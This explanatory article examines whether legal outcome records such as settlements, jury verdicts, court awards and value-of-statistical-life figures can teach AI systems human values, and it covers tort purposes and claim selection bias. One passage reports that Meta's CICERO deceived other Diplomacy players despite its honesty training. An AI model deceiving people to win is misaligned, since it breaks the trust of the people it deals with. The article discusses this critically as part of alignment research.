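# Pitfalls of learning human values from legal and institutional records

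## Legal records and the case for training AI on them

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want in ways that respect what people value. A growing group of legal scholars and computer scientists proposes law as a source for those values. The best-known parts of law's long written record are statutes and judges' opinions, but it also includes the results of a great many disputes over injuries, and many of those results are sums of money. An outcome record is a stored result of a legal or institutional process, such as a settlement, a verdict, a court award or an insurance payment. If the sums in these records tracked the value of a harm, meaning how bad the harm is for the people who suffer it, they would give an AI system a numerical scale of harm based on real decisions, which is otherwise very hard to get.

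Whether the sums do track it depends on how they come about.

### One injury, several numbers

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a shopper slips on a wet supermarket floor and breaks her wrist. Surgery and physiotherapy cost $18,000, and she misses six weeks of work at $1,000 a week. She is also in pain for months, sleeps badly and cannot lift her small son. Lawyers divide these losses into two categories. Economic damages compensate financial losses such as wages and bills, here $24,000. Non-economic damages compensate pain, grief and similar losses that do not come with a bill.

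None of this enters a record until she makes a claim, a demand for compensation addressed to an insurer, an agency, a court or the person she holds responsible. Her lawyer writes to the supermarket's insurer and asks for $110,000. The insurer's claims handler doubts that the staff had time to notice the spill, and offers $28,000. Suppose both sides agree that she has a 60% chance of winning at trial, and that a jury would then award her $84,000, made up of the $24,000 of financial loss and $60,000 for everything else. The expected judgment, which is the claimant's probability of winning multiplied by the amount she would then be awarded, is 0.6 × $84,000 = $50,400. A trial would take time and money, so both sides have a reason to avoid one. They sign a settlement, an agreement that ends a dispute without a judgment, for $47,000. If her lawyer takes a third of the recovery, as is common in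 the United States, she keeps about $31,000.

If the talks had failed, a jury would have decided who was at fault and how much to award. If she lost, the record would show an award of zero for the same injury. Even if she won, the judge might reduce the award before entering judgment, the supermarket might appeal, and the insurer would pay only up to the policy limit. The same injury can therefore produce quite different records, depending on where the dispute ended.

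| Outcome record | Who produces it | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance payment | The insurer | Money that left the insurer on one claim |
| Settlement | The two sides | The sum at which both agreed to stop |
| Verdict | A jury | What the jurors thought the defendant owed, often split by head of damages |
| Court award | A judge | What the defendant owes after any legal adjustment |
| Agency award | A public body, such as a workers' compensation board | What a schedule or formula gives for that type of injury |

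### How a model could learn from the records

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, describes three training methods that would each put the shopper's file to a different use.

Supervised learning trains a model on examples that pair an input with a labelled output. Here the input x would be a description of the case (injury, age, wage, medical bills, place) and the label Y would be the amount paid. Training adjusts the model f until its errors on the examples are small. If the developer measures error by squaring it, the best possible model is f(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average amount paid in recorded cases that look like x. For a new broken wrist, the model forecasts a payment based on what was paid for similar injuries. Anyone who uses that forecast to value the harm is treating the payment as a proxy, a measured quantity used in place of the one that matters.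 Boeglin warns that supervised learning works only where people can agree on what a correct label looks like, as they can for a photograph of a cat but not for the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose between killing five people and killing one. Nobody would dispute the label "$47,000" as a record of what the insurer paid, but people could disagree about whether it reflects how bad the injury was.

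In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. People cannot score every action by hand, so developers often train a reward model to score behaviour or outcomes, then use its scores to train the AI system. In a standard example that Boeglin retells, a robot told only to carry a box across an office as fast as possible will smash a vase in its path. The obvious fix is a negative reward for breaking vases. Developers must then decide how large that negative reward should be, and outcome records seem to provide ready-made values.

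The size of the figure can change what an AI system does. Suppose a system plans the supermarket's cleaning. Mopping during opening hours saves $400 a day and adds a 1 in 200 daily chance that someone breaks a wrist. With a reward model built from the settlement, the expected harm is $47,000 ÷ 200 = $235 a day, so the system mops while people shop. With the jury's figure, the expected harm is $84,000 ÷ 200 = $420 a day, so the system waits until closing time, even though the injury is the same.

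Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a decision-maker values from its decisions. Boeglin suggests applying it to judges. He argues that ordinary conduct is a poor guide to ethics because people do not always act ethically, but that a judge's decisions do arguably show what is legal. The method might be extended to damages, though Boeglin does not go this far, by assuming that a judge who faces injury x picks the award a closest to her own view v(x) of what the injury deserves. Formally, she maximises −(a − v(x))². Her award then equals v(x), and enough awards would reveal the whole function. This result depends on the assumption, because if she also adjusts her awards toward what colleagues gave last year, the same awards fit a different v. Economists treat this as a problem of identification, that is, of whether the data and stated assumptions can single out the quantity sought.

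For this method too, Boeglin requires that the people being observed are trying to do the same thing. Judges who apply the same law may come close to that, but the two sides of a settlement do not, since one wants a high sum and the other a low one.

### The argument for law as a source of values

John Nay, writing at Stanford's center for legal informatics, made the most developed case for learning values from law. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) starts from a problem that every alignment method shares. An AI system needs a way to judge how desirable an action is in a given situation, but developers can score only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of action and situation, and the system will encounter the rest after its release. Legislators and the parties to a contract have much the same problem, since they cannot foresee every case either. Over centuries, lawyers have developed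 methods for applying incomplete instructions to situations that nobody planned for.

Besides law, proposed sources of values for AI include surveys, collections of everyday dilemmas labelled by volunteers, and the beliefs of the developers themselves. In Nay's view, these all lack an authoritative procedure for combining the preferences of people who disagree, which democratic legislatures have. Drawing on the legal theorist Richard McAdams, he treats statutes as evidence of public attitudes, because legislators who misjudge the public can lose their seats. An observer can infer from a ban on using a phone while driving that the lawmakers, and probably their voters, think the combination is seriously dangerous. Legislators can also amend a statute when attitudes shift, so a system that follows current law picks up the change, while one that follows a moral theory written in by a company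 would not.

Nay puts equal weight on what he calls "verifiable resolutions". A court can settle whether an adviser betrayed a client, whereas ethics has no body that could settle a question this way. Short of going to court, one can ask lawyers, of whom the United States has more than 1.3 million. Nay proposes having them grade a model's answers in reinforcement learning. Grading a task is easier than doing it, just as a person who cannot do a backflip can still recognize one.

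He argues that law is the most legitimate source available for learning what people value, without claiming that it captures those values faithfully. He grants that law reflects the history of political power, that legal data carry racial, gender and economic biases, and that nobody yet knows how to weight different parts of the law by how well they express citizens' views.

Boeglin, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar conclusion from legal doctrine. Most earlier writing treated law as a way to identify violations by AI systems. He wants law to teach them, through worked solutions they can imitate. A large part of his argument is that law suits AI training methods. Supervised learning needs general principles joined to many concrete applications, which statutes, regulations and case reports provide, and no rival moral theory has a comparable collection. Reinforcement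 learning needs graders who agree, and lawyers agree about whether an act is legal far more often than people agree about whether it is ethical. Inverse reinforcement learning needs decision-makers with a common aim, and he proposes judges for that role.

Boeglin's evidence on agreement is weaker than his other evidence. He cites a federal court statistic that appeal courts affirm over 90% of district court decisions. But appeal judges in the United States defer to the trial court on many questions, so an affirmance may mean only that the decision was not clearly wrong, rather than that they would have decided the same way. The figure is compatible with broad consensus but doesn't measure it. His point about determinacy is stronger. Courts have to decide the cases before them and their answers are recorded in the reports, whereas philosophers can debate the trolley problem indefinitely. Training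 on legal records also has a commercial appeal, because developers must already keep their products within the law and could use the same work to teach them human values. Boeglin answers the objection that law is flawed by arguing that the available alternatives are less workable and less legitimate.

By 2026 these ideas had become a research field called legal alignment. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey it in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*; the seventeen authors, including Boeglin, come from law, philosophy and computer science. They contrast law with the usual practice, in which companies write the specifications for their own models with little public scrutiny, and they divide the field into three pathways. The first takes the content of legal rules as a target, so that an AI system marketing a product would refrain from fraud whether or not the fraud statute formally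 applies to software. The second uses lawyers' methods of interpreting rules to handle cases that a system's instructions do not cover. The third uses legal concepts as a blueprint for trust and cooperation. Agency law, for example, has long dealt with people who act on someone else's behalf, and Boeglin shows how its duties of loyalty and obedience might carry over to AI assistants. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a "lower bound" on good behaviour, to which developers would add other methods.

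Nicholas Caputo, an Oxford researcher and the second author of that survey, develops the comparison between judges and models in his own paper, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025). He starts with a judge who faces a new case, such as a slip-and-fall claim like the shopper's. She looks for the rule, reads earlier cases for the pattern behind it, and extends that pattern to the new facts. If the precedents support more than one answer, she chooses on grounds of justice, policy or principle. She then gives reasons, which later judges will read. Caputo argues that a language model's process has the same structure. Training data serve as the precedent, the model extends the patterns in them to a new prompt, and alignment training supplies the principles for choosing among the plausible continuations.

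Caputo uses the parallel to match theories of law to training methods. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should decide hard cases by the moral principles that make best sense of the law as a whole. Caputo compares this to Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles guides a model's training. Cass Sunstein describes legal reasoning as analogy from one concrete case to the next, often without agreement on any deeper theory. Caputo compares this to case-based alignment, in which researchers build a store of decided examples and the model reasons from the nearest ones. The judge's reasons are the important detail for anyone interested in outcome records, because they let a later judge see which facts mattered to the decision and whether those facts are present again. The supermarket's settlement contains only the amount, $47,000, and a signature, so a later reader can't tell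 which facts mattered.

### Rules, reasoning and amounts

"Learning from law" can mean different things. A system might learn rules, such as that a shop must clear a spill or warn people about it. It might learn legal reasoning, which is how a lawyer gets from the phrase "reasonable care" and earlier cases to a decision about a spill that had been on the floor for ten minutes. Or it might infer from the amounts paid that a broken wrist is a $47,000 harm.

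Nay proposes the first two, rules and reasoning. In his most concrete demonstration, he built a system around a large language model that turns a court opinion into a series of steps, each with a situation, an action and a "legal reward". In the sample case, Stephen Guinn went to the home of Alan and Cathy Stroud to discuss Alan's life insurance. Guinn warned them that the premiums would rise sharply, and Alan exchanged a term policy with a $60,000 death benefit for a whole-life policy that would pay $30,000. The system labeled the reward at that step "positive for Alan". Two steps later, once the description included the fact that Guinn had hidden or neglected to mention important information, it labeled the same exchange "negative for Alan and Cathy". The rewards are positive, negative or unsure, with no dollar figure attached. A model trained on such records could learn that Guinn wronged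 the Strouds, but not how badly. The demonstration also shows how much a label can depend on which facts the system includes in each step.

Nay comes closer to outcomes in a later, shorter article, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, which calls the empirical consequences of breaking the law "data points for AI". His example is a rule for fiduciaries, such as trustees, whom the law requires to put someone else's interests first. By default, any gain a fiduciary makes through the relationship belongs to the client, and an AI system could learn from this that it should disclose a possible gain and ask for consent. It would learn this from the form of the remedy, and the sum that a particular trustee had to hand over would add little.

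Boeglin also defends rules and reasoning, and he too discusses money. He suggests that developers who design negative rewards could study legal remedies such as disgorgement, which strips wrongdoers of what they gained, and punitive damages, which leave them worse off than if they had behaved. He applies this idea to CICERO, an AI system that Meta trained both to play the board game Diplomacy and to be honest. CICERO deceived other players anyway, seemingly because the reward for winning was strong enough to overcome its honesty training, and Boeglin suggests giving no reward for a win achieved by deception. This is advice about shaping behaviour. The right penalty depends on what CICERO stood to gain, so an observer can learn little from it about how much the deceived players minded.

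He does infer values from spending in one place, where he writes that an AI system that studied government budgets and benefit laws might conclude that society generally values childhood education more than adult education. But a budget, unlike a payment to one injured shopper, is a public decision about priorities, made by a legislature that answers to voters.

Kolt and colleagues discuss both legal rules and legal reasoning, and also propose using legal concepts as a template for design. Caputo writes almost entirely about legal reasoning. None of these proposals depends on the idea that the money paid for an injury measures how bad the injury is.

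Dollar amounts are still tempting as training data because they seem to fill a gap that rules leave. Both Nay and Boeglin concede that law is much clearer about what people must not do than about what they should do. A rule against negligence does not specify how many minutes of delay are worth a slightly smaller chance of a fracture when the cleaning system has to choose. Any system that trades one risk against another needs magnitudes, and dollar payments are the largest source of them in the legal system. Developers have already trained models on recorded outcomes.

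The arguments for learning from rules are much weaker when applied to amounts. Nay bases his case for legitimacy on elections and legislatures, but no voter endorsed the $47,000; an insurer and an injured woman agreed on it because each preferred it to a trial. His argument about verifiable resolutions is also weaker here, because a bank statement can verify that the insurer paid but not that the amount was right for the injury. Lawyers who agree that the supermarket was careless may still disagree widely about what the pain was worth, so the consensus Boeglin wants from graders is weakest for the part of the sum not backed by an invoice. Nay also advises training on facts that more data can settle, such as whether citizens put climate risk ahead of endangered species, and leaving out matters of chance, such as a defendant's middle name. A settlement mixes the two, since some of the $47,000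 comes from the wrist injury and some from which claims handler opened the file and how soon the shopper needed the money.

Distortions in the records therefore affect the three projects unequally. The duty to clear up a spill is the same whether the shopper settled, sued or went home and told nobody. Legal reasoning is more exposed, because a system learns it largely from published opinions and a settled dispute usually leaves none. Amounts can be distorted at every step from the fall to the payment. Suppose a second shopper slips on the same floor and has the same fracture and the same six weeks at home, but earns $8,000 a week. Her economic damages are $66,000, compared with $24,000 for the first woman. A system that learns from amounts would record the second broken wrist as the much greater harm, although a system that learns rules would draw the same lesson from both falls.

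## Deciding what a payment for harm is meant to measure

Courts, insurers and agencies pay for injuries for several reasons, which justify different amounts. A developer would therefore have to decide what the payments measure even if every injured person made a claim, every valid claim were paid, and no payment depended on luck or a good lawyer.

A death shows the differences most clearly. Say a delivery van with worn brakes kills a 40-year-old electrician at a pedestrian crossing. She earned $60,000 a year, spent $20,000 of it on herself and expected to work another 25 years. She leaves a husband and a daughter.

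### Five purposes and their amounts

| Purpose of the payment | What the amount depends on | Amount for the electrician's death |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the family's finances | Her earnings, spending and remaining working years | About $1 million |
| Compensate lost wellbeing | The grief of the people she leaves | About $450,000 |
| Deter careless conduct | What people would pay to be safer | $14.2 million |
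| Punish | How blameworthy the company was | From nothing to about $12.7 million on top of compensation |
| Acknowledge a wrong | What the payer would feel as a real sacrifice | No particular sum |

The financial loss is the simplest to work out. The electrician brought home $40,000 a year after her own spending, which comes to $1 million over 25 years if wage growth and interest cancel out. A funeral adds perhaps $10,000. American courts start from a calculation of this kind. If the van had instantly killed a man with no income, spouse or dependants, most courts would therefore have to award only his funeral costs, an uncomfortable result that the legal scholars Posner and Sunstein (2004) discuss in *Dollars and Death*.

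No payment can give the electrician her remaining years back. When Posner and Sunstein surveyed the law, only five states allowed damages for a dead person's own lost enjoyment of life, so in most states that leaves her family's grief to compensate. For non-economic loss, the fund Congress set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001 paid a flat $250,000 for each victim plus $100,000 for each surviving spouse and child, which would give this family $450,000. Posner and Sunstein also tried to estimate grief directly. They took a study in which a widowed person needed an extra $100,000 a year to be as happy as a married one, assumed the loss lasts five years, and arrived at about $500,000 for a spouse. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

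A court could instead set the payment so that companies maintain their brakes. A company that cares only about money will repair a van when the repair costs less than the damages it would otherwise expect to pay. The damages therefore have to equal the full harm of the death, including the victim's own loss. Pressman, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, grants that damages meant to compensate may rightly leave out this loss, since the dead arguably can't be compensated, but he argues that leaving it out deters deadly activities too little. The payment also has to be larger if companies sometimes avoid paying. If they pay for only half of the deaths they cause, each payment has to be $28.4 million to have the same effect, even though the harm of each death is unchanged.

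Punitive damages depend on the defendant's conduct. A mechanic's honest mistake and a manager's decision to skip brake inspections for a year can lead to the same death, but normally only the manager's decision would justify punitive damages. *Saving Lives Through Punitive Damages* (2009), from the law firm Horvitz & Levy, summarizes a rule that Joni Hersch and W. Kip Viscusi have proposed for such cases, which sets total damages at the value economists give to preventing one death. Under this rule, a jury that had awarded this family $1.46 million for finances and grief would add about $12.7 million in punitive damages. A model trained on the total would count the manager's misconduct as extra suffering.

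Radin (1993), in *Compensation and Commensurability*, describes payment as redress: it makes the wrongdoer recognize the wrong and shows the victim that other people take her rights seriously. Radin builds on Louis Jaffe's older argument that money can carry this meaning because society values it so highly, and she adds that a business has nothing else important to give up. Redress comes with no formula for the amount. A payment of $50,000 might be a painful sacrifice for a driver who owns one van, while a national chain would hardly notice it.

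Actual awards mix these purposes, and the mix has changed over time. Goldberg (2006), in *Two Conceptions of Tort Damages*, concludes from old decisions and treatises that until the late nineteenth century courts aimed for "fair" compensation rather than "full" compensation for everything the victim had lost. In a dataset that includes awards from before and after that change, the older amounts may therefore measure something different from the newer ones.

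### Putting a price on a small risk

The $14.2 million in the table does not come from asking what a life is worth. Economists start from willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to avoid a harm or a risk of it. Suppose that better brakes would remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for each of the 10,000 people who use a crossing, and that each of them would pay up to $1,420 for this. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average the brakes would save one of them. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life, or VSL. In symbols,

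VSL = R / q,

where R is what a person would pay and q is the risk that the payment removes. Posner and Sunstein call the number "just a construct" and think its name misleading, because it is a price for bearing risk. Nobody at the crossing has offered to die for $14.2 million.

Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to put up with the harm or risk. In standard theory, it nearly equals willingness to pay when the risk is small. The two diverge when the harm is large, because people cannot pay more than they have but can demand any amount. In experiments, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler found a gap even for ordinary objects, which people were reluctant to give up once they owned them. Posner and Sunstein leave open which measure the law should use. The choice depends partly on who holds the right. If pedestrians are entitled not to be run over, it seems natural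 to ask what they would accept, whereas willingness to pay treats safety as something they have to buy.

Agencies take most of their evidence from wages. Researchers compare the pay of people in more and less dangerous jobs, adjust for age, education, experience, marital status and gender, and treat the remaining difference as the price of the extra risk. *Risk without reward* (2023) attacks this method and calls wage compensation for hazardous work a myth. Some evidence supports the critics. Posner and Sunstein list estimates of the value of a life from $0.7 million to $16.3 million in 1997 dollars, and mention studies in which non-union workers earned less when they faced more risk and African-American workers received no significant premium. People with few alternatives, or with little information about the danger, may be unable to get employers to pay for it. That explanation is much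 more plausible than a literal reading of the result for African-American workers, which would value their lives at zero. Posner and Sunstein answer that enough workers seem informed to establish a price, and that purchases of cars and housing give broadly similar figures.

The official values now in force depend heavily on the agency. The $14.2 million is the US Department of Transportation's value for analyses with a base year of 2025, from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department's value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the increase reflects only changes in prices and real incomes. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled its own value for people under 18, to about $26 million, but it reversed the decision in February 2026. The reasons given in its *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical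 Life* (2026) are that the doubling rested on four survey studies, two of them from outside the United States, and that it would have halved the value of a person's safety on her eighteenth birthday.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) went further in an analysis of a rule on gas turbines. It announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes the agency's reasons. The EPA's analysis still links fine particles to premature death. Whoever is right about the estimates, a developer who entered the missing values as zeros would teach a model that these deaths cost nothing, which the EPA did not claim.

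### Before the accident and after it

When the loss is purely financial, the timing of payment makes little difference. A driver who creates a 1% chance of $1,000 in damage could pay everyone at risk $10 in advance, or pay $1,000 to the person whose property he hits. Fair insurance can convert either payment into the other. Timing does matter when the loss is a death. Beforehand, 10,000 living people each bear a small risk and could enjoy a payment of $1,420, but afterwards the person who bore the entire loss is dead and cannot spend anything.

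Viscusi, in *The Value of Life*, therefore distinguishes the value of a life for deterrence from its value for insurance. People buy insurance to move money into situations where they or their families will need it more. The electrician's death leaves her family short by about $1 million, so a sensible policy would pay about that much. Valuing her own life would have given her no reason to pay premiums for a further $13 million. Viscusi supports using risk-based values in regulation and in assessing liability, but concludes that paying them as compensation gives people more insurance than they would want.

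Posner and Sunstein try to reconcile the two by imagining a life insurer with a legal right to collect the $14.2 million from the van company. The insurer could pass the money on to all its customers as lower premiums, which would compensate them for the risk while they were still alive. The scheme is coherent, but life insurers generally have no such right, and people without a policy would receive nothing.

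Recorded payments after a death are much lower than valuations made beforehand. Posner and Sunstein used a sample of 2001 trials in large American counties, in which the median award for a death was $961,000 and the mean was $3.8 million. The September 11 fund paid a median of $1.7 million. Most regulators at the time valued a prevented death at between $5 million and $6.5 million. Regulators' figures also varied much less than awards did. Posner and Sunstein list awards of $276,000 for the death of a nine-year-old and $7.5 million for that of a nine-month-old. They propose that courts count the victim's own lost life, and that regulators add survivors' losses and let their figure vary with the type of risk and the people exposed to it. They expected average wrongful-death damages to at least double as a result.

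The same split can appear within one agency. In *The Fatal Failure of the Regulatory State*, Viscusi observes that many agencies value preventing a death at around $9 million or more when they write a rule, but often impose quite low penalties when a company breaks the rule and someone dies.

An AI developer that used court awards to learn the value of preventing a death might repeat a mistake Ford made. According to the Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives*, a review of a book by Viscusi, Ford's risk analysis of its Pinto car valued lives at the level of damages in wrongful-death cases, which was $200,000 for each death by burning. At that value, a safer fuel tank cost three times as much as the lives it would save were worth. A value four times as high would have reversed the result. Jurors later learned that the safer tank would have cost $11 a car. In *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental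 risk decisions*, Viscusi suggests that the huge punitive awards that followed such analyses may have taught car makers to avoid weighing safety against cost at all. He wants them to start doing so again, using the value of a statistical life instead of court awards.

### Why wealth changes the price of an equal harm

Willingness to pay rises with wealth even when two people would suffer equally. To see why, suppose that a person's wellbeing depends on her wealth w as ln(w), a common assumption under which an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. An injury would lower her wellbeing by an amount d, which is the same for everybody. The most she would pay to avoid it, p, is the sum that leaves her exactly as well off as the injury would:

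ln(w − p) = ln(w) − d

p = w(1 − e^(−d))

With d = 0.01, everybody would pay 0.995% of their wealth. A person with $30,000 would pay about $299 and a person with $300,000 about $2,985. The injury is no worse for the richer person, but an extra dollar adds only about 1/w to her wellbeing, a tenth of what it adds for the poorer person, so she must give up ten times as many dollars to lose the same amount of wellbeing. The logarithm makes the ratio exactly ten, but the richer person would pay more under any function in which each extra dollar adds less wellbeing than the last.

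Under the same assumptions, willingness to accept is w(e^d − 1). For this small injury, the person with $30,000 would accept about $302, almost the same as the $299 she would pay. For a catastrophic injury with d = 2, she would pay at most about $25,900 but would demand about $191,700.

Someone who has only the payments has to infer the losses from them. A payment of about $300 fits a person with $30,000 who faces a loss of 0.01 equally as well as a person with $300,000 who faces a loss of 0.001, a tenth as bad. Without knowing each payer's wealth, they can't distinguish these cases, however many payments they have. Even if they know it, the calculation works only if ln(w) describes both people's wellbeing on the same scale, which they can't confirm from the payments.

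Defenders of willingness to pay have a serious argument when the people who benefit from a protection also have to pay for it. *The value of a statistical life* (Sunstein, 2013) calls these "Easy Cases". If a regulator made the person with $30,000 spend $2,985 to avoid the small injury, she would lose about ten times as much wellbeing from the expense as she gained from avoiding the injury. Her own, lower figure is therefore the right guide. The argument does not apply to the electrician, because the van company would have paid for the brakes.

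American agencies use one value of a statistical life for rich and poor alike. Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, reviews the dispute over this practice. Its supporters argue that it respects people as equals and takes harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich, while others strongly object. Posner and Sunstein had earlier called a single value a blunder under the agencies' own theory, which relies on what the people affected would pay. Agencies chose the uniform figure as a policy, and a model could not have learned it from wages. Damages based on earnings, by contrast, depend directly on the victim's income. Weighting payments by income is one possible correction, but it also requires a view about how much a dollar matters to different people.

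### Harms without a common scale

All of these calculations assume that harm and money can be measured on one scale. Radin asks whether a payment of $100,000 for a lost arm means that an arm is "worth" $100,000, and she finds that American law has no settled answer. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements are influential summaries of the common law, treats financial loss as something that damages can fully compensate. But for bodily harm and distress, it wrote that "there is no scale by which the detriment caused by suffering can be measured". It also allowed a "very rough correspondence" between the award and the suffering, which would be impossible without some scale.

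Radin traces this ambivalence to a disagreement about what choices reveal. In an example she adapts from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a man takes a job in a distant city for $100,000 more than he earns now and gives up the company of his spouse. James Griffin, another philosopher, would infer that the man values her company at less than $100,000. Raz thinks this does not follow, because people in our culture do not understand such a decision as a trade. Radin agrees with Raz. Her law students split on the question, and she found no argument that changed their minds. Anyone who applies inverse reinforcement learning to payments in effect accepts Griffin's inference.

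Sunstein's view is similar to Radin's. In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*, he argues that people value things in ways that don't reduce to one larger value, and that no single metric measures all human goods. This is compatible with his work on regulation, as long as the value of a statistical life is only a price for small risks.

The main reply is that someone still has to decide how much the van company pays, and as Posner and Sunstein point out, an award of zero is "hardly less demeaning" to the dead than a price. Mather, in *Law-making and Incommensurability*, argues that lawmakers can still make many rational choices without a common measure. Craswell, in *Incommensurability, welfare economics, and the law*, argues that incommensurability, even if it is real, would not defeat economic justifications for legal decisions. The supermarket's cleaning system also has to choose.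 When it mops during opening hours, it saves $400 and accepts a 1 in 200 risk of a broken wrist, so it treats a broken wrist as costing less than $80,000, whether or not its developers believe that money and injuries can be measured on one scale. If it applies a cut-off of $80,000 in one aisle and $20,000 in another, it will allow more injuries than it needs to for the money it spends.

This reply shows that somebody must choose an amount, but not that past payments reveal the right one. Payments made as redress may still be useful, since jurors who award more for a lost arm than for a broken wrist probably consider it the worse injury. Reiff, a political philosopher, notes that some theorists treat commensurability as more demanding than comparability. Two injuries can be comparable if people can rank them, even when nobody can measure how much worse one is. A model could then learn from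 awards which injuries are worse, but it could not infer that an injury with an $840,000 award is ten times as bad as one with an $84,000 award.

### Writing down the target

Developers have to choose among these targets before they collect any data. Otherwise, they will probably adopt whichever one the most convenient data measures.

The developers should write down whose losses count and which kinds of loss count, because an award for the electrician's family leaves out most of what she lost herself. They should state whether the harm is valued before people face the risk or after the injury. If the target is a sum of money, they must also decide whether it is what people would pay to avoid the harm or what they would accept to bear it, and whose level of wealth to assume. If they doubt that harm can be measured in money, they can ask the model only to rank harms.

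An insurer that wants to forecast next year's costs can define its target in one line, as "the amount we will pay", and its settlement records contain exactly that. The developers of the cleaning system need something closer to "the least that a shopper of average wealth would accept, before entering the shop, for each 1 in 10,000 risk of a broken wrist, counting pain and lost wages but no punishment". Nobody has observed that amount, and the developers would have to state the assumptions they use to estimate it from the $47,000 settlement, which is a different quantity.

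## Finding the harms that leave no usable record

There is a record of the shopper's $47,000 settlement because she knew she was hurt, blamed the supermarket and found a lawyer to write to its insurer. Most injured people never take all three steps, and in studies of hospital patients, those who don't tend to be older and poorer than those who do. The recorded cases therefore differ systematically from the unrecorded ones, and this selection effect distorts what anyone can learn from the records. More cases are lost later, when the record of a dispute stays in a private file or a court clerk enters the wrong code for the outcome.

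### Naming, blaming and claiming

Before an injury can lead to a payment, the injured person has to take three steps. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, call them naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognizing that an experience was an injury. In their example, shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing, and claims for asbestosis, a lung disease, began only once they saw their condition as a problem. Blaming means holding someone else at fault and believing that something might be done about it. Claiming means asking that person or company for a remedy. A dispute begins when the other side rejects any part of the claim, so the insurer's low first offer to the shopper started one.

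Felstiner and his co-authors argue that most cases drop out at these early steps, and that naming may matter more than any later decision. Naming is also the hardest step to study, because a researcher who asks shipyard workers about their breathing may prompt some to notice that they are ill. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) add in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* that the steps blur into one another and that many unperceived injuries "simply have no hope of being recorded".

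Surveys can measure what people do after they recognize a harm. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, surveyed more than 17,000 adults and put detailed questions to roughly 3,000 who had suffered a significant injury or illness in 2017. According to Ellen Bublick's summary in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, about 261 of every 1,000 such injuries and illnesses led the person to blame someone else, 71 led to a request for compensation and 21 led to a lawsuit.

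Many of the other 739 probably involved no wrongdoer, since people can fall ill without anyone being at fault. But some people give up a payment because they wrongly think someone must be to blame. Only 29% of those who became hurt or ill at work filed for workers' compensation, which does not require fault. The most common reason people gave for not filing was that it "wasn't anyone's fault".

People were much more likely to seek compensation when the harm was severe. Among those who blamed someone else and called their condition extremely serious, 93% did. Bublick views the low overall rate more favourably than the RAND researchers do, because 2% of tens of millions of harms is still a large number, especially if it includes many of the worst ones. That is a fair point about the courts, but for a developer it means that the records cover catastrophic injuries much better than ordinary ones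 such as a broken wrist.

### Starting from hospital records

A survey can identify only people who know they were hurt. In medicine, researchers can also find the others because hospitals keep notes on all patients, including those who never suspect a mistake. Doctors read a random sample of the notes, decide which patients were injured by their treatment and whether negligence caused the injury, and then search for the same patients in insurers' claim files.

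The Harvard Medical Practice Study did this for New York State. *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients* (Brennan, Leape and Laird, 1991) estimated from the study's sample that negligence had injured 27,179 of the roughly 2.7 million patients discharged in 1984. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) then matched the sampled patients to statewide malpractice claims.

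Of the 280 patients in the sample with a negligent injury, only eight filed claims, which is 1.5% after weighting the sample to represent the state. Without the matching, the rate could have been mistaken for 13%, because New York had about 3,570 claims, or one for every 7.6 negligent injuries. That figure is too high because most of the claims in the sample came from patients in whom the reviewers had found no negligent injury.

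Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the exercise in two states with much less litigation. They counted any demand for compensation as a claim, even without a lawsuit. Bismark, Brennan and colleagues (2006), in *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury*, took the method to New Zealand, where a public agency compensates patients, who often don't have to prove negligence and rarely use a lawyer. Magnéli, Unbeck and colleagues (2019), in *Only 8% of major preventable adverse events after hip arthroplasty are filed*, applied it to hip replacements in Sweden, where filing is free and hospitals must by law tell injured patients about their right to claim.

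| Study | Place and year of treatment | Records reviewed | Injured patients | Share who claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localio and colleagues | New York, 1984 | About 31,000 | 280, through negligence | 1.5% |
| Studdert and colleagues | Utah and Colorado, 1992 | 14,700 | 161, through negligence | 2.5% |
| Bismark and colleagues | New Zealand, 1998 | 6,579 | 210, eligible for compensation | 2.9% to 4.8% |
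| Magnéli and colleagues | Sweden, 2009 to 2011 | 1,998 patients | 744, with major preventable injuries | 8% |

New Zealand has two figures because the agency accepted some claims that the reviewers would have rejected. The percentages are based on few claims, only four in Utah and Colorado, so they cannot show whether patients in one country claim more readily than those in another. Sweden's 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 15%, so even at the top of that range, 85% of the injured patients never asked for money.

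Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, disputes the inference from the Harvard study that most malpractice claims have no basis. He argues that the data fit the opposite conclusion about equally well, and that the legal system filters out most of the weaker claims. His objection concerns people who filed claims, so it does little to change the finding about the 272 negligently injured patients in the New York sample who filed none.

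### Who goes missing

The missing patients, who make up 97% of the injured, differ from claimants in most of the ways that researchers have measured, so a developer's dataset would be distorted as well as small.

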